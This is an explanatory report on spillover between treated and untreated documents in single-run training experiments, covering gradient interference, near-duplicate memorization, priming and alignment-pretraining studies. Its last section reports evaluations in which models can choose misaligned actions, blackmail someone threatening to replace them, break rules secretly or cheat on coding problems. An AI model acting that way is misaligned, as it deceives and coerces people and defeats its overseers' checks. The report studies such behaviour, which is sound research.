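# Spillover between treated and untreated documents in a shared training run

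## How an experiment can be run inside a single training run

A within-run experiment measures the effect of a change to a language model's training data without training a second model. The developer changes randomly chosen documents in one training run, leaves similar documents as they were, and then compares how the finished model behaves on the material covered by each group. This works like a randomized trial in medicine, with documents in place of patients. Such trials depend on the assumption that treating one unit doesn't affect the results of the others. But in a training run, all the documents affect the same model, and a model that has learned something from one document tends to apply it to similar ones. Treating some documents can therefore affect the results for the untreated ones, which statisticians call spillover.

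### What a document does to a model

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. It is trained on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and computes a loss, which is high if the model gave that token a low probability. The program then calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, and moves them all slightly in those directions. This adjustment is called an update, or gradient step. A document affects the model only by changing its parameters, and later documents change the same parameters again.

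Each update combines a large amount of text. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the research institute AI2, was trained on 4 trillion tokens and then went through a shorter second stage, called mid-training, of 23,852 updates. Each of these updates covered 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. A thousand-token document would make up roughly a two-thousandth of an update. Measuring the effect of changing such documents therefore requires either changing many of them or using a very sensitive measure.

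### The price of a second run

To measure the effect of a change in training, researchers would ideally train many models with the change and many without it, then compare the averages. Comparing just one model of each kind is less reliable because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, so two runs can differ even without the change. At small scale, researchers do something close to the ideal. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), a study of what a single training example does to a model, used 32 separate small training runs of nearly ten hours each.

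Frontier models, the most capable of their time, cost far more to train. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected runs of more than a billion dollars by 2027. That projection has held up well. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 graphics processors for 90 to 120 days, at an estimated operating cost of $500 million to $1 billion. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training an earlier model, xAI's Grok 4, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A control run costs about as much again, and produces a model that the developer expects to be worse than the one it already has, or at least no better.

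Besides costing money, a control run would take processors away from research or from paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing describes computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and as falling short of customers' demand.

A large developer could presumably afford to train a twin of one model, identical except for the decision being tested, if the question mattered enough. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the runs behind released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and other work.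 But a training set reflects many decisions, each of which would need its own twin, and a single pair of runs doesn't show how much two runs differ by chance.

Sometimes an existing model can serve as the control, so only the treated model has to be trained. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* repeats AI2's mid-training of OLMo 2 1B and uses the model AI2 had already released as the control. The experimenters reconstructed AI2's data order and trained their own model on the same chunks at every position except the planned substitutions. They could do this because AI2 publishes its data, intermediate models and recipe. The developer of a new frontier model has no existing model to use as a control in this way.

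### What researchers do instead

In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) sort the substitutes for the ideal experiment into three strategies and judge each by four kinds of validity taken from the social sciences. An estimate has statistical validity if it is reliable given a finite, noisy sample, and internal validity if it reflects a causal effect. It has external validity if the effect carries over to the model or units of interest, and construct validity if what was changed and what was measured match the research question. They argue that every reduction in compute puts at least one of the four at risk.

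In the *proxy approach*, the researcher runs a proper experiment but replaces part of it with something that needs less compute, most often a smaller model. The result may not hold at full size, though sometimes it does. König and colleagues point to a model of 67 billion parameters whose performance its developers predicted accurately from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But if an ability appears only above a certain size, researchers can't study it with a proxy below that size. The researcher can also keep the large model and change the treatment instead, for example by fine-tuning a finished model on the documents rather than including them in pretraining. This may measure a different effect, because fine-tuning usually goes over the same texts several times and so exaggerates how much a model memorizes from a single pass.

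In the *observational approach*, the researcher compares existing models whose recipes differ and tries to work out which differences matter, without training any new models. Confounding makes this difficult. Newer models have better architectures than older ones, but their developers have also chosen the training data with benchmarks more in mind, so comparing models by date cannot separate the two influences.

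That leaves the *single-run approach*, in which the researcher finds the population for the experiment inside one run. In a study of memorization, for instance, the documents are the units, including a document in the training set is the treatment, and the model's loss on that document is the outcome. Both groups share the same architecture, learning rate and random seed, so none of these can explain a difference between them, and a run contains enough documents for a precise average. (In a variant of the approach the researcher calculates the control result from theory. An auditor who inserts random test strings into the data knows from the binomial distribution how often a guess about which ones went in would be right by luck.)

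In many of the within-run studies that König and colleagues review, the researchers had to compare groups that were not randomly assigned, so they needed further assumptions to make the groups comparable. One team assumed that if the trained documents had been left out of training, the loss on them would have followed a trend parallel to the loss on the untrained documents. A developer who controls the data can avoid this problem by assigning documents to groups at random.

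### An example, and the terms it needs

Suppose a developer has 20,000 documents about how an AI system should behave, with 50 on each of 400 topics, such as admitting a mistake to a user or declining to flatter. Every document describes the right conduct, but none gives reasons. The developer suspects that a model would pick up the conduct more reliably if the documents explained why it is right, and so adds an explanation to a randomly chosen half of them. The developer then trains a model on all 20,000 documents in the same run, tests it on prompts related to each document, and records how often it shows the conduct described there. This example and its figures are invented, and the rest of the report uses them.

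The *treatment* is the change the developer makes to a document or to its use, such as adding, removing, rewriting or labelling it. In the example, the treatment is the added explanation. The *outcome* is what the developer measures on the trained model for each document or topic. In the example, it is the percentage of related test prompts on which the model shows the conduct. If a document has 20 related prompts and the model admits its mistake on 14 of them, the outcome is 70 percent.

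A document's *potential outcomes* are the results it would have under each treatment it might receive. For the document on admitting a mistake, the developer would observe one percentage if the document carried an explanation and another if it did not. The developer sees only one of these percentages, because the document goes into the run either with the explanation or without it. The effect of the treatment on a single document therefore can't be observed, so experimenters use averages instead.

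*Randomization* makes the averages comparable. A computer picks 10,000 of the 20,000 documents at random, so a document about some easily learned conduct is as likely to end up in one group as in the other. This property is called exchangeability, meaning that a document's group is independent of its potential outcomes.

With randomization alone the developer is not yet entitled to a conclusion. Number the documents from 1 to n, and let aᵢ be 1 if document i receives an explanation and 0 if it does not. In full generality the outcome of document i could depend on the whole list of assignments, written Yᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ). With 20,000 documents there are 2 to the power of 20,000 such lists, and so, in principle, that many potential outcomes for each document. The *no-interference assumption* cuts them down to two:

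Yᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = Yᵢ(aᵢ) for every possible list of assignments.

The assumption is that a document's outcome depends only on its own treatment. For example, the model's score on the document about admitting a coding error would have to be the same whether or not the document about admitting a wrong date had received its explanation. This is one part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). The other part, consistency, requires that the outcome the developer observes for a document be the potential outcome for the treatment it received.

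If there is no interference, each control document's score is its untreated outcome, Yᵢ(0). The control group is a random sample, so its average estimates the average score all 20,000 documents would have had without explanations. The treated group's average likewise estimates the average of Yᵢ(1), the score with explanations. Subtracting the control average from the treated average gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect.

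If it fails, "the effect" no longer has a single meaning, and three quantities need separate names.

- The *direct effect* is the change in a document's outcome when the developer treats that document and holds the treatment of all others as it is: Yᵢ with aᵢ = 1, minus Yᵢ with aᵢ = 0, and every other a unchanged. An example is the gain on prompts about coding errors from explaining that one document while the other 19,999 stay exactly as they were.
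- *Spillover* is the effect of treating some documents on the outcomes of others. If the model gets better at admitting coding errors because of the explanation in the document about wrong dates, that gain is spillover.
- The *total effect* is the difference in average outcome between a run with every eligible document treated and a run with none treated, that is, the average over all documents of Yᵢ(1, …, 1) − Yᵢ(0, …, 0). In the example it is how much better the model would behave if all 20,000 documents had explanations than if none had.

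Without interference, the average direct effect equals the total effect, so reports of ordinary trials seldom distinguish them. The developer in the example has to decide whether to write explanations for the whole collection, and so presumably cares about the total effect, which compares explaining every document with explaining none. The run includes neither situation, because both group averages come from a model trained on explanations for half the documents. If those explanations also improved the control group's results, the comparison understates what explaining every document would achieve.

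### Why interference is the weak point

Spillover was a concern in experiments before language models. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, borrows an example from the statistician Donald Rubin, in which a researcher tests fertilizer on plots so close together that rain washes some of it from one plot onto the next. Farm researchers can fix this by leaving more space between the plots. Jeunen studies web platforms that compare recommendation algorithms by giving each a random share of the visitors while all of them learn from a common pool of data. In a simulation with eleven items to recommend, pooling the data changed the ranking of the algorithms. Those that always chose the item that looked best did very well, because they could use what algorithms that explored more had found. When each algorithm learned only from its own data,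 Thompson sampling, which explores more, won. Visitors were properly randomized in both cases, but this did not prevent spillover through the pooled data.

A platform can keep separate data for each algorithm, although each algorithm then has less data. A within-run experiment can't do this, because it avoids the need for multiple runs by training one model on all the data. König and colleagues call interference a central threat to single-run designs because training on one document updates the parameters that the model then uses to process the next, so the potential outcome of the second document depends on the treatment of the first. They describe the no-interference assumption as "strained" and add that interference, unlike exchangeability, has received little discussion in the literature.

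*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) reports ten experiments conducted in a single training run and a test of whether they interfered with one another. Those experiments covered subjects as different as school mathematics and watermarks, whereas the developer's documents are much more closely related. When half of the 20,000 documents are treated at random, a control document about admitting mistakes shares its topic with 49 others, about 25 of which include an explanation of why admitting mistakes is right.

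## How training on one document changes what the model does with another

An explanation in the document about a wrong date can improve the model's answers about coding errors only by changing parameters that those answers also depend on. Calculus gives the approximate effect of one such change. Experiments with memorized text, email addresses and invented facts show which kinds of similarity between documents matter in practice.

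### What a single step does

Write θ for the full list of a model's parameters and Lᵢ(θ) for its loss on document i. The gradient of that loss, gᵢ, is a list of the same length. Each number in it is the rate at which the loss on document i rises as one parameter increases. An update on document i moves every parameter a little way against the gradient:

θ′ = θ − ηgᵢ

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the move. Document j played no part in this calculation, but its loss depends on the same parameters. To find the change in that loss, multiply the distance each parameter moved by the rate at which that parameter raises the loss on j, and add up the results. This sum is a dot product:

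Lⱼ(θ′) − Lⱼ(θ) ≈ −η gⱼ · gᵢ

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) shows, in a derivation for language models, that the approximation leaves out terms that shrink with the square of the learning rate. Training on document i lowers the loss on document j if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative. Swapping i and j gives the same dot product, so at any given moment in training, a step on either document would change the loss on the other by the same amount.

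A model with two parameters, u and v, is enough to show all the cases. Suppose both start at zero and the learning rate is 0.01. One training step on document A moves u to 0.02 and v to 0.01.

| Document | Loss | Gradient at the start | Dot product with A | Predicted change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: admitting a coding error | ½(2u + v − 1)² | (−2, −1) | 5 | −0.050 | −0.049 |
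| B: admitting a wrong date | ½(u + 2v − 1)² | (−1, −2) | 4 | −0.040 | −0.039 |
| C: a recipe | ½(u − 2v − 1)² | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: a story about hiding an error | ½(u + v + 1)² | (1, 1) | −3 | +0.030 | +0.030 |

Training on document A improves the model's predictions of document B about four-fifths as much as its predictions of A, although the model has not trained on B. Its predictions of the recipe don't change, and its predictions of the story get worse.

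In the developer's experiment, a control document isn't absent from the run. It goes in without its explanation, and that version has a gradient too. What spills over from treating document i is therefore the difference that the explanation makes:

spillover from i to j in one step ≈ −η gⱼ · (gᵢ with the explanation − gᵢ without it)

Here gⱼ should be the gradient of whatever the developer measures for document j, such as the loss on a good answer to one of its test prompts. So two nearly identical documents can have little spillover between them if what the treatment adds to one is irrelevant to the outcome measured for the other. Spillover can also be substantial between documents on different topics when they receive the same kind of explanation.

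These effects add up over the run. A control document about admitting mistakes has about 25 treated documents on its own topic and about 9,975 on other topics. If each off-topic document had a hundredth of the effect of a same-topic one, all in the same direction, together they would contribute about four times as much as the 25 same-topic documents. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for harmful effects, using "collision" for the damage from a few strongly conflicting updates and "erosion" for the damage from many weak ones that push the same way.

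### Where the dot product comes from in a language model

In a language model, each token of a document contributes its own gradient. Ren and Deng's team use a framework from *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) to split the dot product of two tokens' gradients into parts that are easier to interpret. One part is the prediction error, which is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for every other token, minus the probabilities the model assigned. If the model already gave the right token a probability of 99 percent, this error is close to zero, so training on that token has little effect on the predictions for any other text. The other part is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two contexts.

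Training on one document can affect predictions on another in two ways. The first effect is strong when the same tokens appear in similar contexts in both texts. The second can also occur between different tokens. The matrix that turns internal representations into token probabilities gives some tokens overlapping directions, so a training step that raises the probability of one token can also raise that of another. Training on a French sentence can therefore affect predictions on its English counterpart. Ren and colleagues found that their formula tracked the changes they measured after a single training step.

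Similarity of this kind seems to be fairly stable over training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that it changed much less than the prediction errors did in a network that classifies handwritten digits. For language models, *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* credits Ren and Sutherland with finding that the relative influence of one text on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. An experimenter could then measure similarity on an early copy of the model and use it for later stages, although this may be less reliable in pretraining, which changes a model far more than fine-tuning does.

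### Optimizers, repetition and forgetting

Developers rarely use the plain step described above. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps running averages of each parameter's past gradients and of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A parameter whose gradients are usually small therefore moves further for a gradient of a given size. In effect, Adam weights each parameter's term in the dot product, which can change whether a step on one document makes the model better or worse at predicting another. In the two-parameter example, comparing A with the recipe gave products of 2 for u and −2 for v. If Adam gives v four times the weight of u, the products become 2 and −8, and a step on A now makes the model worse at predicting the recipe. The running average of gradients also spreads each document's gradient over several later updates. Ren and colleagues say that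 both of their channels persist under common variants of the optimizer, but a similarity score that ignores the weights may rank pairs of documents wrongly.

Repeating a document adds further steps in much the same direction, each usually smaller than the last because the prediction error shrinks. Later training on other material may undo part of the effect. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, measured how long such effects last. They inserted paragraph-length false facts into the fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion parameters, using up to 200 different phrasings of each fact, and then continued training without them. Forgetting was fast at first and then levelled off. After only ten presentations of a fact, the model could still produce some of the fact's keywords 10,000 steps later. It forgot plausible versions of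 the paragraphs and versions with the words in random order sooner.

The directions of the updates fit this result. Cosine similarity measures how closely two updates align, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, with 0 meaning they are perpendicular. It was 0.88 between the updates from two successive blocks of presentations of the same fact, but only 0.003 between the updates from the fact and those from the fine-tuning task. Later training therefore moved the parameters in directions almost unrelated to the fact. This suggests that spillover may last long after training on the treated documents ends, especially if the rest of the data is unrelated to them. But most of these experiments used batches of only two texts, so a false fact made up half of an update, far more than one document's share in a large training run.

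### Shared wording

Two documents most obviously have similar gradients when they contain the same words in the same order. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested what happens when a developer removes a text but leaves its near-copies. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model the first 25, and checked whether it produced the other 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences. The researchers deleted these sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

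When the researchers deleted only exact copies of the full 50-token sequences, the new model still completed up to 40 percent of them. They searched the data for near-duplicates of a few randomly chosen examples and found some for every one. A much stricter filter deleted any passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a sequence. After this filter, the model could still complete about 1 percent of the sequences, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

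If an experiment removes one copy of a document but similar copies remain in the training run, the removal may show almost no effect. The developer could wrongly conclude that the document didn't matter, when the model had learned the same thing from the similar copies.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models could complete a text after fine-tuning only on corrupted versions of it. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens that the models were very unlikely to have seen, made up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each, and fine-tuned existing models on them. Even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original word for word when about half the tokens had been replaced with random ones. Models could also generally complete the original when letters had been randomly switched between upper and lower case, which changes the tokens but not the words. They mostly failed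 when the text had been cut into short overlapping pieces surrounded by random tokens. Larger models generally succeeded more often than smaller ones under the same conditions.

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) dispute the suggestion that models reproduce text they haven't been trained on. In their view, a near-duplicate is functionally part of the training data, and a model may complete other texts because they are predictable. They recommend comparing each training text with a similar text from outside the training data. On Wikipedia articles, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 correctly produced ten-token endings about 24 percent as often when it had not trained on them as when it had. In a study of spillover, a high score on a control document may likewise come from treated documents that resemble it, or the text may have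 been predictable anyway.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measure the effect of training on a near-copy as a fraction of the effect of training on an exact copy. They generated artificial sequences of 100 tokens and flipped a coin to decide whether to add each one, along with a set of altered copies, to the training data. After further training an existing model on this data, they tested how well its token probabilities revealed which sequences had been included. They then found how many exact copies would have made the sequences equally detectable.

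In the reported models, a copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced had between 0.60 and 0.65 of the effect of an exact copy, and a copy with 50 replaced still had between 0.13 and 0.19. In one model, reversing the relative order of a tenth of the token pairs reduced a copy's effect to about 0.53 of an exact copy's. An earlier version of the work, *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), found that ten copies with four tokens changed gave a detection score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ten exact copies, 0.59 for a single exact copy and 0.50 for guessing.

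Shared meaning contributed surprisingly little to memorization. A paraphrase was worth only 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy, depending on which model had written it, and paraphrases that kept more of the original four-token sequences were worth more. A copy with 15 tokens replaced at random, which badly damages the sense, was worth 0.43. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch may rely more on meaning. Their measure also favours wording, because it tests how well a model has memorized one exact sequence. A developer who measures loss on the documents themselves is using a similar test, unlike one who measures whether the model admits its mistakes.

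Near-copies are common even in training data from which duplicate documents have been removed. In one such public dataset, SlimPajama, the researchers examined sequences that still occurred about 1,000 times. Each had on average about 4,000 further versions within 14 edits, and more than 20,000 within 50. Some came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few details. A developer who generates 20,000 documents with another language model could easily produce similar templates.

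### Shared pieces of information

Documents with little text in common can still share a name or another short piece of information. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, studied this with email addresses. They inserted real addresses from the published Enron emails into Wikipedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the result. They saved a copy of the model after each tenth of training and gave each copy 25,000 short prompts from ordinary web pages. They counted an address from the training data as extracted if it appeared in an output.

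Borkar and colleagues found that some email addresses did not appear in the outputs of the first copy of a model saved after training on them, but appeared later, after the model had trained on other text. They call this "assisted memorization", and in some of their settings it accounted for as much as a third of all memorization. To find the cause, they took the addresses that had surfaced this way, deleted any text containing the names in those addresses from the intervening training data, and repeated that stage of training. The model no longer memorized 167 of the 177 addresses.

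The model might have failed to produce many of the addresses after any change to the data, so that result should be compared with a baseline. The same study provides a rough one. For four addresses, the researchers repeated the intervening training seven times with fresh text chosen without regard to names, and an address became extractable in 35.7 percent of the trials on average. After the deletions, the figure was 10 in 177, or about 6 percent. The comparison is loose because the baseline covers only four addresses, but it suggests that the effect of overlapping text is closer to a drop from 36 to 6 percent than to a drop from 100 to 6 percent.

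A second test supports the same explanation. Many addresses share a first name, and only some of them surfaced. A simple statistical model was used to identify which ones surfaced, based on overlaps with later training text and counts of surnames and email domains. Of the addresses it picked, 94 percent had surfaced (its precision), and it found 87 percent of those that had (its recall). The overlaps were the most informative feature.

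The researchers then did something close to a spillover experiment with separate runs. They trained ten models on growing sets of the addresses, from 10 to 100 percent in steps of 10. The model trained on all of them revealed more than seven times as many addresses from the first tenth as the model trained on that tenth alone. In 41 of 45 comparisons, adding other people's addresses exposed more of those already in the set.

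Removing addresses could have the same result. When Borkar and colleagues deleted the extracted addresses and trained again, new ones appeared, and this also happened when they deleted a random tenth. To check whether chance explained this, they retrained five models on unchanged data. The models trained after deletions revealed more addresses than any of the five. The new addresses had been nearly memorized from the start, judging by the probabilities the original model gave them. The outcome measure may be part of the reason, because these tests took only the model's most likely continuation of each prompt, so one memorized address could keep another from appearing. The loss on each address would be less affected by this competition. In any case, an experimenter can't assume that spillover has the same sign as the treatment's direct effect.

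### Shared facts and form

Training on a new fact can also change a model's answers to logically unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this "priming" in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They wrote 1,320 short texts, each leading up to one of twelve keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. One text describes hurricanes as popular gathering places and ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion. They trained a model on one text at a time, substituting it for one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive updates. They then measured how much this raised the keyword's probability after unrelated openings on the same theme. After training on the vermilion text, the model was more likely to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

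The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in its context before training. Priming occurred mostly when this probability was below about one in a thousand. This pattern held in three model families and appeared after just three presentations of a text, spaced twenty updates apart. Priming was much weaker across themes. For example, a text about a colour had little effect on questions about jobs. When the researchers inserted two texts with different themes together, each caused as much priming as it did alone.

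The gradient account plausibly explains why surprise matters, because an improbable token leaves a large prediction error and so causes a large update. But if this were the full explanation, the texts that a model learned more strongly should also prime it more. Sun and colleagues found such a link in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and they say they still don't understand the mechanism.

They also found two ways to reduce priming. The first was to rewrite a text so that intermediate statements led up to the surprising keyword and made it less improbable. This cut the priming score by a median of 75 percent in PaLM 2 and 50 percent in the other two models, when applied to the 48 texts that had primed most. The second was to discard the largest 8 percent of the parameter changes, which cut the score by a median of 96 percent in PaLM 2. The model still learned the original text with both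 methods. The first is more useful to an experimenter, who can check in advance whether the added explanations contain wording to which the model assigns very low probability. But rewriting the explanations changes the treatment, and discarding updates changes training on the control documents as well.

In all these cases the documents shared words, names or a theme. The closest laboratory precedent for a treated document helping an untreated one is an older experiment whose documents had no particular facts in common. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and randomly chose each one's birthday, birthplace, university, subject and employer. They trained small models on biographies of all of them, fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

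With one biography per person, a model could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6 percent correctly. Everyone got the same treatment within each run, so the 86.9-point difference is a total effect. Another run included the extra biographies for only some people, called celebrities. Accuracy also rose significantly for the others, although their biographies had not changed. Comparing the two groups within that run would therefore underestimate the effect of the rewriting.

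Their analysis of the models' internal representations suggests that the celebrities' varied biographies led the model to tie facts to a person's name rather than to the preceding sentences. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a simple classifier reading its internal state could hardly predict a person's employer until the word just before the employer's name. When the model had trained on five reordered versions, the classifier could predict all the facts almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them. If training on celebrities makes the model tie facts to names for everyone else too, the spillover is a method of storage rather than any particular fact.

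Another of their experiments shows how large this spillover can be. The training data contained biographies of everyone and, from the start, questions and answers about half the people. The model correctly answered 86.6 percent of questions about the other half. If the treatment is adding questions about a person, comparing the two halves within this run could show an effect of at most 13.4 percentage points. Without any questions in the training data, the model would presumably have answered hardly any correctly, since it answered only 9.7 percent correctly when the questions came later, in fine-tuning.

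### Which measures of similarity predict spillover

Measures that compare wording work well when the outcome is a piece of text, but the choice of measure matters. Matching 50 tokens at a time missed the near-copies that let the model still produce sequences Liu and colleagues had deleted, while matching five at a time caught almost all of them. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, worked well as a predictor across the altered copies that Shilov and colleagues tested. Copies with more edits had less effect on the model.

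For other outcomes, these measures can be too high or too low. In the biography experiment, most of the biographies would have scored as similar on shared wording, because they came from the same sentence templates, and as unrelated on shared facts. Neither score would have shown that the treatment was teaching the model something that applied to everyone in the biographies.

Another common choice is embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Ren and colleagues compared this with measures that use gradients, or approximations to them, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used four tests, each with a perfect score of 1. Two involved finding training examples of the same type as a given example, one using sentence transformations and the other mathematics problems. The other two involved finding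 the Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish translations of an English question, one using general exam questions (MMLU) and the other school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

| Measure | Sentence tasks | Mathematics tasks | Translated exam questions | Translated mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
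| LESS (uses gradients) | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| HyperINF (uses gradients) | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| First channel only | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Both channels | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Embedding similarity did little better than chance on the first two tests, perhaps because it reflects a text's topic more than what the model has to do with the text. The first channel, which depends on the texts requiring the same tokens, was nearly perfect on those tests but much weaker across languages, where the second channel helped. On the translated exam questions, HyperINF did better than the two channels combined.

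These scores measure how well each method recovers categories that the researchers had chosen, not how well it predicts measured spillover. In a more direct test, the researchers trained the model on only the 5 percent of mathematics examples with the highest scores. It then solved 63.6 percent of the test problems, compared with 61.0 percent after training on a random 5 percent and 58.7 percent with LESS. This advantage is smaller than the near-perfect scores in the table might suggest.

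The gradient account suggests a more specific comparison for the developer's experiment than any of these. The developer would compare the change an explanation makes to a document's gradient with the gradient for a good answer to another document's test prompts. High similarity would be a reason to put the two documents in the same group when assigning treatment. Low similarity for every pair would not rule out a large combined effect, because the explanations all teach the model that good conduct has reasons, and the weak effects of thousands of them could add up.

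## How far the effect of alignment documents spreads

The developer wants the 20,000 documents to teach the model how to behave, not just to reproduce their text. Users will put the model in situations that no document describes, so it would be of little use if it admitted its errors only when a prompt closely resembled one of the documents. The explanations are supposed to help in those situations. But the test prompts for the control documents are also situations that the treated documents don't describe. If the explanations work as intended, they will improve the model's answers to those prompts too, and the two groups may end up with similar scores. This spillover would come from the generalization the developer wants, whereas spillover in a study of memorization is a nuisance that comes mostly from near-copies.

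Researchers call a model aligned if it acts as its developers intend, and misaligned if, for example, it deceives its users or resists shutdown. Alignment documents are written to shape this behaviour, and several teams have tested how far they change a model's behaviour beyond the situations they describe. All the teams compared models from separate training runs.

### Stories about good and bad AI

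In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether a model picks up behavior from reading about AI systems. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. The treatment was a set of synthetic papers, news articles, stories and film plots in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice, and it made up about 1 percent of the data for two of the models. The AI chose the aligned action in one model's documents and the misaligned action in the other's. The third model had only the ordinary data, and for the fourth the researchers removed most discussion of AI.

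The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each giving a scenario and two possible actions. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the questions from texts on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind, describing similar scenarios. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook, so those questions measure how documents about some scenarios change a model's choices in others. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

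| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary data without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary data plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary data plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI cut misaligned choices by 36 percentage points on the questions they covered and by 34 points on the textbook questions, which they didn't cover. If a developer had trained only this model and used the textbook questions as the control group, the documents would have looked slightly harmful, because the model chose the misaligned action on 9 percent of the covered questions and 6 percent of the textbook ones. Randomly assigning questions to the two groups would have removed the 5-point gap they started with, but the documents' apparent benefit would still have been only about 2 points.

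The documents about misaligned AI raised misaligned choices by 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones. If those figures are accurate, comparing the two sets of questions within that run would have recovered the whole effect. But a 6-point change is less certain than a 36-point one, because the researchers trained only one model per condition, each taking about 20,000 hours of processor time, and their error bars cover only differences in prompt wording.

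The textbook questions were also fairly similar to the documents, since the same AI model wrote both on the same subject and in the same two-option format. We can't infer from the near-complete spread between them whether the documents would change what a model does in a long conversation or when it can use software tools.

### Tests further from the documents

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, used some of the same documents to train a larger model and tested it in more varied settings. The researchers started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one version on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI, or about 340 million tokens, and another on 230,000 documents about misaligned AI. A third version skipped this stage. All three then went through the same training in mathematics,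 coding and reasoning, which included reinforcement learning, a method that rewards the model for answers that pass an automatic check. None had any safety training.

On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the version trained on documents about aligned AI scored best and the one trained on documents about misaligned AI scored worst, as expected. The gaps between the three versions were smaller than in the original study, and smaller on the textbook questions than on the article questions.

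The researchers then ran seven chat tests. One used real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to elicit deception, and another gave the model a chance to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it. The two treated versions scored about the same on five tests. The version trained on documents about aligned AI did better on blackmail, and the version trained on documents about misaligned AI did better on a benchmark of hard trade-offs involving human well-being. In agentic tests, where a model carries out a task in several steps, the researchers gave the models chances to break rules secretly and coding problems they could pass only by cheating. The three versions' average scores on these agentic tests did not differ significantly.

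So far the effect seems to fade with distance, which would suit a within-run experiment, but the comparison with the baseline complicates this interpretation. On every chat test, both treated versions scored at least as well as the version with no extra documents, and on two tests they scored substantially better. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more salient to the model, regardless of how the AI in them behaves.

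If the researchers had trained only the two treated versions, they could easily have concluded that the documents did almost nothing to chat behaviour, because comparing two treatments on one topic removes any effect they share. This is an inference from the results, not OpenAI's own conclusion, but the earlier study shows a similar pattern. After post-training, the model that Tice and colleagues had trained on text about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary data alone. OpenAI's baseline skipped a stage of training, however, so the shared gain could instead come from the 340 million extra tokens, regardless of their subject. A fourth version trained on the same number of unrelated documents would have helped to separate the two explanations.

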